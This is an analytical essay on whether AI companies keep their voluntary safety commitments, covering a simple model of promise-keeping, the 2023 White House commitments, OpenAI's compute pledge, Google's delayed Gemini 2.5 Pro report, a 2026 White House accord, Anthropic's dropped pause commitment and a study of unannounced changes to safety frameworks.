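An AI developer could make a promise more credible by giving outsiders a way to penalize it for breaking the promise. It could write the commitment into its contracts with customers, or deposit money that goes to independent safety researchers if it misses a deadline. Thomas Schelling recommended dividing a large promise into small ones, so that a party that cheats early gains little and loses the rest of the arrangement. A company that makes a four-year commitment could report on it every three months.

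Companies have good reasons to avoid strictly binding promises. A promise tied to a badly designed safety test can force a company to delay a harmless model. A careful developer may also fall behind rivals that have promised nothing and take less care, an argument Anthropic used when it dropped its commitment to pause. These objections apply mainly to promises about what a company will do with its models. They are much weaker against a promise to report what it has done, since a company can publish an embarrassing quarterly figure without giving up a launch.

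### A model of when companies keep their word

A short calculation shows how much depends on whether outsiders would notice a broken promise. Suppose being believed is worth *V* to a company each year, starting next year, because it brings in customers and staff. A discount factor, δ, measures how much the company cares about the future. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 today, a gain of 10 the year after is worth 8.1, and so on. The value today of being believed forever is:

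δ*V* + δ²*V* + δ³*V* + … = δ*V* ÷ (1 − δ)

Now the company gets an opportunity to gain *b*, once, by breaking a promise. Outsiders detect the breach with probability *d*, and if they do, they never believe the company again. On average, then, breaking the promise costs *d* times the value of being believed. The company resists the temptation if:

*b* ≤ *d* × δ*V* ÷ (1 − δ)

With *V* = 10 and δ = 0.9, being believed is worth 90 to the company. It therefore resists any temptation up to 90 if outsiders are certain to detect a breach, but only up to 18 if they would detect one breach in five. Faced with a temptation worth 60, it would keep a promise whose breach is certain to be detected and break one with the lower detection rate, even if it was equally sincere about both.

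| Discount factor | Largest temptation resisted if *d* = 1 | Largest temptation resisted if *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 190 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 18 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 8 |

A company that is short of money or afraid of losing a race cares less about later years, so its discount factor is lower. At 0.8, it breaks its promise for a gain of 60 even if everyone will see it do so.

To detect a broken promise, somebody has to see what the company did, and outsiders then have to agree that it broke the promise. If each step has a 45% chance, the probability of detection, *d*, is about 0.2. Because both steps are necessary, a promise that the company carries out in public but nobody can interpret is about as weak as a clear one that it carries out in private.

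Only large penalties can make up for poor observation. A fine *F* for every detected breach raises the limit to *d* × (90 + *F*). If *d* is 0.2, the fine would have to be 210 to deter a temptation of 60. Raising *d* to two-thirds would deter it without any fine. California's maximum of $1 million per violation, under SB 53, is small for a company with billions in revenue, so the law probably does more good by making breaches visible than by punishing them.

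A breach rarely destroys all belief in a company, as the model assumes it does, because real audiences forgive, forget and disagree. If it destroyed only a third, the limit of 90 would fall to 30. Companies may also keep promises that the model predicts they would break, because managers think they should or staff refuse to help break them. The calculation ignores conscience, and this is useful mainly because outsiders can't observe it. The model also assumes that the future will be much like the present. A developer that expects its next AI model to give it a decisive lead might decide that nobody's trust will matter afterwards, and then the threat of losing trust would no longer restrain it. Nobody can measure *V* or *d* for a real company, so the formula is better for comparing two promises than for predicting whether a company will keep either.

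### The White House commitments of 2023

The most thorough check on AI companies' promises concerns a list of eight that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed in July of that year, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. They committed to:

- test their models for dangers, using both staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
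- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- carry out research on risks to society
- work on problems such as climate change and cancer

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, and zero for the rest. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

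| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The abstract of the published paper gives an average of 54%, although the scores it lists average 52.5%. xAI did not sign the commitments, so it has no score.

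The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insiders who might steal a model. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. This roughly fits the simple model, since a company needs no outside pressure to keep a promise to describe what its product can do.

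The study measures disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so on the other commitments they lose points for not publishing information they never promised to publish. Companies also have good reasons to withhold some information. A detailed account of how a company watches for thieves would help the thieves, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government.

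Wang and colleagues accept these points but defend their method. The companies had made the commitments in public and said they supported transparency, and they could raise their own scores by publishing more. No company met all three indicators on weight security, but for each indicator at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so companies could publish something without giving away their defences. A spy would learn very little from a sentence such as "We have a programme to detect insider threats, and we are not describing it."

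Their defence succeeds if the scores measure how much reason the companies have given outsiders to believe them. It does not support the stronger claim that the companies broke nearly half their promises. The low security scores are the weakest evidence of actual conduct, because security is the subject on which companies can most reasonably stay silent. A zero is still some evidence of poor security, since companies with good security and an easy way to mention it would tend to do so.

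Some of the scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. And since the evidence came from the companies, a company could earn a point by saying it had done something, without anyone checking.

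Some of the commitments were too vague for anyone to check. In one, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research" and protecting privacy and children, which is an aspiration phrased as a promise. The two scorers used the same criteria but initially agreed on only 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%. With that much disagreement, a company accused of breaking such a promise can usually argue that it kept it.

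Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, gives examples. The companies had promised rewards for reporting flaws, but Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded cases in which someone uses prompts to bypass a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, thought that even a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". He also found no sign that Meta tested whether its models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention explicitly. Meta replied that it tested for the ability to carry out cyberattacks independently, which could be a step towards self-copying. The reply is reasonable, but Meta had promised a different test.

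### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

OpenAI's promise of July 2023 looked much firmer, since it had a number and a time limit. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new Superalignment team. In May 2024 both resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

*Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to one of them, nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", spread "over the next four years", and those words allow very different amounts. Suppose the company had 100 units in the first year and doubled its total every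 year:

| Meaning of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of each year's total | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The most generous reading gives the team 15 times as much as the least generous. Even the least generous was worth a lot in 2023, but a company could delay most of it until the fourth year and still say until then that it was on schedule.

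Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Leike by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. In August 2024, after US senators asked about the pledge, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what it had said in July 2023. The new wording could mean a larger amount, because it no longer mentions 2023. But "safety efforts" could include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which any company selling a chatbot would pay for anyway, whereas the original promise was for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

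On this evidence, OpenAI did not give the Superalignment team what a reasonable reader of its announcement would have expected in the first year. Whether it broke the promise as worded is harder to say, because the four years run until July 2027 and the wording allows for a late start. Altman gave no figures to settle this. The company may well have been sincere in July 2023. Demand for its products then grew so quickly that in November it temporarily stopped accepting new ChatGPT subscribers, and any chip the researchers used was unavailable to paying customers. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided its chips, and they learned of the shortfall only because former employees talked. If OpenAI had published figures on that division every three months, the promise would have been much harder to neglect.

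### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Anyone could see whether Google had documented its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had made some of the relevant promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them, publish safety frameworks, and set limits beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model unless they could reduce the risk. They also agreed to be publicly transparent about how they did this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

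Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and within days offered it to free users of its chatbot, without publishing a safety report. A Google executive told *TechCrunch* that the release was experimental, that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. *TechCrunch* noted that Google had also not published a report on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available. On April 16, Google published a six-page document on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which critics said contained little about dangerous capabilities. It published a fuller version on April 28.

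In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers.

Read literally, the Seoul text supports Google more than its critics. It required an assessment before deployment, which Google says it carried out, and it set no deadline for telling the public. The critics have a better case under the 2023 White House commitments, in which Google agreed to publish reports, including safety tests, for all significant new public releases. Those set no deadline either, but a report is most useful to people deciding whether to use the model, and by mid-April people had already been using it for three weeks. The label "experimental" doesn't change much for users, because an experimental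 model can give the same dangerous answer as a finished one.

The delay kept important information from readers in March. Google's later technical report said the model had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the more serious level at which the company's framework calls for stronger protections.

Outsiders could see at once that the report was missing, so the first step of detection in the simple model was certain. But the promise had no date, so they couldn't agree that Google had broken it, and no customer or regulator penalized Google for the delay. Adding "on release day" to the original promise would have prevented most of the argument.

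### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest set of promises is broader than the earlier ones and about as easy to evade. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that here simply means AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fills about a page and describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

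1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
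4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. According to Mascellino, the accord acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

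Some signatories described the document modestly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (IANS, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start and said it aimed to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended.

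Outside auditors should make it more likely that somebody notices a failure, but under the accord they report to the company's own board, which can keep an unwelcome finding private. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells such assessments, adds that the accord does not define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that a company could hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main dangers. Her firm would gain from stricter rules about who qualifies, but anyone can check her point against the text. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

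The accord has defenders who are not party to it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. A voluntary agreement can move faster than Congress, and this one gets rivals who disagree sharply about the risks to accept the same four layers. It also gives employees and journalists a text to quote in pressing a board for an explanation if it has no independent committee a year from now.

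Existing law could give parts of the accord some force. The FTC has long treated a broken public promise to consumers as a possible deception. In 2011, for example, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. If an AI company advertises that independent auditors have checked its controls when they haven't, it risks a similar case, and perhaps one under SB 53. But a company that signed the accord and then never mentioned it again would be much harder to pursue.

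The companies could make the accord more credible without waiting for a law. Wang and colleagues recommended that anyone who signs such commitments publish a report six months later on what they have done about each one, and which of those things they would not have done otherwise. The six signatories' reports would be due at the end of March 2027. Each company could name its auditor, describe what the auditor did and did not examine, and say whether the board committee had met.

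## Changing or dropping a published commitment

Developers have to revise their safety frameworks because nobody in 2023 could write good rules for every model of 2026. But a framework gives outsiders little assurance if the company can rewrite any rule that becomes burdensome. Anthropic faced this objection in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

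### When a revision breaks a promise

Some revisions are easy to defend. Anthropic's first framework required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of changes that it once finished the tests three days late, and that it extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed testing. Loosening a rule just after breaking it looks bad, but Anthropic admitted the lapse and gave a reason that other testers could assess, and slower, more careful tests may serve the rule's purpose better.

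Developers usually reserve the right to amend their frameworks, so readers know that details may change. But if a company can also cancel its main promise whenever it likes, the promise only describes the company's current policy. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if the person who makes it remains free not to keep it.

American courts have ruled on when a company may withdraw a policy that people were counting on. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that it would end the policy the following April to compete more successfully. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that the company could end the policy without showing that its business plan had been materially affected. Under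 the ruling, an employer may end an open-ended policy if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits that employees have already earned.

Notice of changes to a safety framework matters for reasons similar to those for an employment contract, because it gives people time to object or change their plans. It is harder to address the situation of people who have already relied on a commitment. A researcher who took a job because of a promise, or a legislator who decided that a law could wait, cannot get those years back when the company amends its framework.

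A company's reasons for changing or dropping a commitment count for less if it knew about them when it made the commitment. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house can fairly back out if they break a leg, but not because the boxes are heavy.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In bold type, the company wrote that it would "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to build them grew faster than its ability to meet the safety requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

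The policy allowed the board of directors to approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The company expected most changes to be "incremental", but could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. In a footnote on ordinary competition, it wrote that other companies' language models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

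In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

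Anthropic also dropped a smaller promise before it came due. It had said it would define the tests for level 4 before first training a model that needed level 3 safeguards. It abandoned that commitment in March 2025, two months before it activated those safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the reason was that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels.

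Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the main promise, describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company said it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the general commitment to pause. The new version took effect on February 24, the day the company announced it. Anthropic now distinguishes the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

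| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Restrict deployment and training, with an exception for careless rivals | No general commitment to pause |
| Protecting models from theft by governments | Required if AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Recommended for the industry |
| Future safety work | Standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | Public goals, which are not binding |
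| Public account of risk | Key findings about capabilities and safeguards | Overall risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic lists its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and promises to grade its progress openly. The goals include centralised records of all critical AI development and unconventional research projects on security. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched those projects and finished an internal report on data retention. It also replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones. This is an encouraging start, though making the projects work will be much harder than launching them. In its risk reports, Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the dangers. Its rules on redaction and outside review determine how much of that reasoning other people can check.

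Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead over everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't promise to delay its models.

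None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic expects. The company concedes that "in many cases" it will not know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. After readers asked for clarification, it added in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. By July, in version 3.4, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Any company is free to pause, so these additions show outsiders Anthropic's attitude but do not commit it to anything.

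### The collective-action argument

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy, and the world could end up less safe. Economists call this a collective action problem, because each company might prefer that everyone slow down but lose by slowing down alone.

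The argument depends on numbers that Anthropic did not supply. Suppose, using invented figures, that rivals would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic paused, and that Anthropic's own models would add 2 percentage points if it continued. Continuing would make the world safer only if Anthropic's research and influence cut the rivals' risk by more than 2 points. If competition from Anthropic also made its rivals hurry, adding another point, the benefit would have to exceed 3 points. Nobody can measure the real figures, but a company with products to sell has a strong incentive to estimate them in its own favour.

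Every developer could make the same argument by pointing to a less careful one. A pause by one company might also persuade others that the danger is real. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have spurred action on the collective problem. They doubt that a company would have the same effect if it admitted in a report that the risk was unacceptable but carried on anyway.

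Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that crossing a danger threshold would provide clear evidence to show governments, but tests for biological weapons had not shown whether the risk was low or high. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It said the safeguards at higher levels might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". The company could have defined those safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

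The old policy also gave Anthropic's managers an incentive to interpret ambiguous test results as safe, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a long pause. That incentive is weaker if the company can publish bad news without stopping work. This is probably Anthropic's best argument, because it would apply even if its rivals were no threat. However, it is a better argument for changing how the company reports risk than for letting it continue work whatever the report concludes.

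Some of the reasons Anthropic gave were not new. In 2023 it had considered the possibility that rivals would be careless, and had mostly rejected that as an excuse. To show how hard the highest levels of security would be, it cited a 2024 report in which RAND called protection against the most capable attackers "currently not possible". That report came out a year before Anthropic described its required safeguards as achievable. The ambiguous tests and the disappointing politics are better reasons, because the company learned about them mostly by trying. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

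### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He said some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from government-backed hackers. These conversations were private, and outsiders have only his account of them.

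In a public exchange before the change, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Mowshowitz reprints the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the policy's conditions, not promising that they would never change. His words can be read that way, but someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic could easily have taken them as a promise.

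Both critics thought Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it was not going to follow. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said the company should never have published it. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the rule. But both wanted the company to accept some blame for making the promise.

Anthropic says in its defence that it always called the policy a living document, followed its procedure for amending it, and explained the change openly. It did not lower any existing safeguards. Habryka acknowledges that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had described the commitment to pause as less firm than many of his colleagues did. Karnofsky argues that a company should avoid binding itself when it knows too little to choose good rules.

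Williams and Freund viewed the change fairly negatively at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. Anthropic instead dropped the promise and said so, which they considered the best of the three options. They wished it had made more commitments within its own control, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

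Williams and Freund's reassurance rests partly on the exception in the old policy, which they say made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But the exception applied only once a rival had crossed a threshold without proper safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it relied on its general right to amend the policy rather than the exception. Williams and Freund themselves say the company gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct people who thought so.

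On this evidence, Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense of the word, although it followed its own rules for changing the policy. It had presented the pause as the policy's main feature, and people had relied on it. It had also said that most changes would be "incremental", so no reader would have expected it to remove the pause. It announced the change on the day it took effect, which gave outsiders no chance to object beforehand. In Anthropic's favour, it gave detailed reasons and acted before any model had triggered a pause. Secretly ignoring the promise, or rewriting it in the week of a launch, would have been much worse.

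A fair judgement of whether Anthropic should have kept its promise depends on what the company knew in February 2026. By that standard, its case was reasonable but poorly supported with evidence. Later events won't settle the question. If no catastrophe follows, that won't show that the collective-action argument was sound, just as getting home safely doesn't show that a driver was right to run a red light. A catastrophe caused by a rival wouldn't show that Anthropic should have paused, either.

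The change mattered in practice. Version 2.2 required at least protection against theft by governments for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Nine months after dropping that requirement, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might imminently reach the successor to this capability threshold. The company has since revised the definition more than once, so the old and new thresholds do not match exactly, but the old promise might have become burdensome to keep within a year.

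### How often companies leave changes out

Anthropic announced that it was dropping the pause, but other changes in the same revision got much less attention. Louis Yiven Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often developers change a commitment without telling readers. Zhu collected the published safety frameworks of 12 developers and each company's own account of its revisions. Seven of the companies had published more than one numbered or dated version. From those, Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 instances of a commitment through them.

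A commitment could be anything from "we must" to "we may". Zhu counted a change as material if it affected at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what happens as a result

The study classified each material change by whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Suppose a company drops a promise to let outsiders test its safeguards. The change is announced if the company writes "We no longer promise outside testing", only partly announced if it writes "We have updated our rules on outside testing", and silent if its account never mentions outside testing.

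With *M* material changes, of which *P* are partly announced and *S* are silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) ÷ *M*

lenient rate = *S* ÷ *M*

Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account from the company. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was 64% (252 of 392), and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30% (118 of 392). For Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0, Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 27 were silent and 31 partly announced, giving a strict rate of 67% (58 of 86) and a lenient rate of 31% (27 of 86).

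| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

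xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. The largest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes. In an earlier one, xAI weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Zhu gave no silent revision rate for xAI because there was no account to compare with the text. xAI's absence from the table should not make it look better than companies that explained some of their changes.

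In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its promises, but did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The only item on that list had been the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by an example, AI progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It removed the number and the dates, then announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. It replaced this commitment with a discretionary clause about outside evaluation and did not mention the change in any of the 12 items in its changelog.

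Across all 12 revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it is not enough to conclude that the frameworks became weaker overall. Meta's revision, for example, weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57. Counting every new commitment as a strengthening would lower the share to 48% (230 of 479), but would overstate the improvement, since a company can add several vague promises while removing a strict one.

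Companies were less open about changes that loosened their obligations than about changes that tightened them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) went at least partly unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). By a standard test, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The test overstates the certainty because it treats every change as independent, and one person may write a company's whole changelog. However, the gap also appeared within seven of the eight revisions, all except Anthropic's first.

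### What the study can support

Language models did much of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu, who wrote the rules and knew the hypothesis, then decided disputed cases. The checks were three repeat runs, a blind recoding and coding by two further models, but no second person coded the documents independently. The models came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Its two revisions had a combined strict rate of 62%, close to the overall 64%, and a combined lenient rate of 24%, below the overall 30%. Those figures alone cannot show whether the models favoured Anthropic.

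The coders agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the company had announced it. They mostly disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affects the strict rate much more than the lenient one. Two of the checking models had agreement scores of 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. On the same sample of changes, their coding gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's. The general finding probably holds, but the exact percentages could easily move by several points.

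The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of separate commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Every material change also counts equally, so removing the promise to pause counts the same as removing the list of capabilities. A company that announced its most important change but left out several minor ones could therefore get a worse score than a company that announced the minor changes and left out the most important one.

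Zhu says that leaving a change out of a changelog does not show an intent to hide it. The people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook changes to individual commitments. This would explain why companies also leave out improvements. It does not explain why they leave out weakenings more often, but the writers may be more eager to describe the new policies they championed than the old ones they gave up. Whether or not the omission is deliberate, a reader who trusts the changelog will misunderstand what changed.

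### A duty to list every change

Two sets of rules already require developers to explain changes to their frameworks. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months. They must also send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

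A developer could comply with either rule by describing its changes in general terms. For example, "We made our security requirements more flexible in response to new evidence" gives a justification without identifying the requirements that were removed. In Zhu's sample, the strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but there is no sign in them that it made companies more open.

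Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Longer explanations would not be enough. A low silent revision rate was more closely linked to the number of separate items in a company's account than to its length in words, although the sample of eight revisions is too small to establish this firmly.

A company can also publish a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic did this for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. In that version, Anthropic promised to record differences from earlier drafts in its changelog, but the entry for 3.0 calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. Zhu checked the redline from 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes. On their own, the two written summaries Anthropic published with it would have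 left two of those changes unannounced or only partly announced.

A redline gives a corrected comma the same prominence as a deleted promise. A list of material changes would be easier to use, but the company would decide what counts as material and could leave changes out. Publishing both would let readers check the list against the edits. This would take little work, since the company already knows what it changed, and it could not cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse, since the documents are public.

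Readers also need the old versions. Anthropic keeps past versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, but it withdrew three earlier versions of a separate framework that it uses to comply with the law. Outsiders cannot check that framework's itemised changelog without the old texts. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers replaced a document under the same address or version label, two of them with material changes. A duty to list changes could discourage developers from writing specific commitments, since vague ones rarely need amending. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set some minimum content for frameworks.

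The list for version 3.0 could have included a line such as "Removed: our commitment to keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards". Anyone could have checked that line against version 2.2 in a few minutes and asked Anthropic why it dropped the commitment.

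## How and when developers report their own failures

When a model misbehaves during a test or a safeguard stops working, outsiders usually find out only if the company tells them, an employee talks or somebody notices the damage. They rarely have anything to compare, whereas anyone can find a change missing from a changelog by comparing two public documents.

### Why bad news is the better test

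Honest and dishonest companies both publish good test results, so publishing them is poor evidence of honesty. Admitting a failure hurts a company, so an evasive one will do it less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that candid companies report 90% of the failures they find and evasive ones report 20%. If an outsider initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either, seeing it voluntarily report a failure should raise her estimate that it is candid from 50% to about 82% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2)). She should probably also think less of its competence.

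A confession is good evidence of honesty only if the company could have stayed silent. When a journalist already has the story, most evasive companies will confess too. If 80% of them do, an outsider's belief that the company is honest should rise only to 53%.

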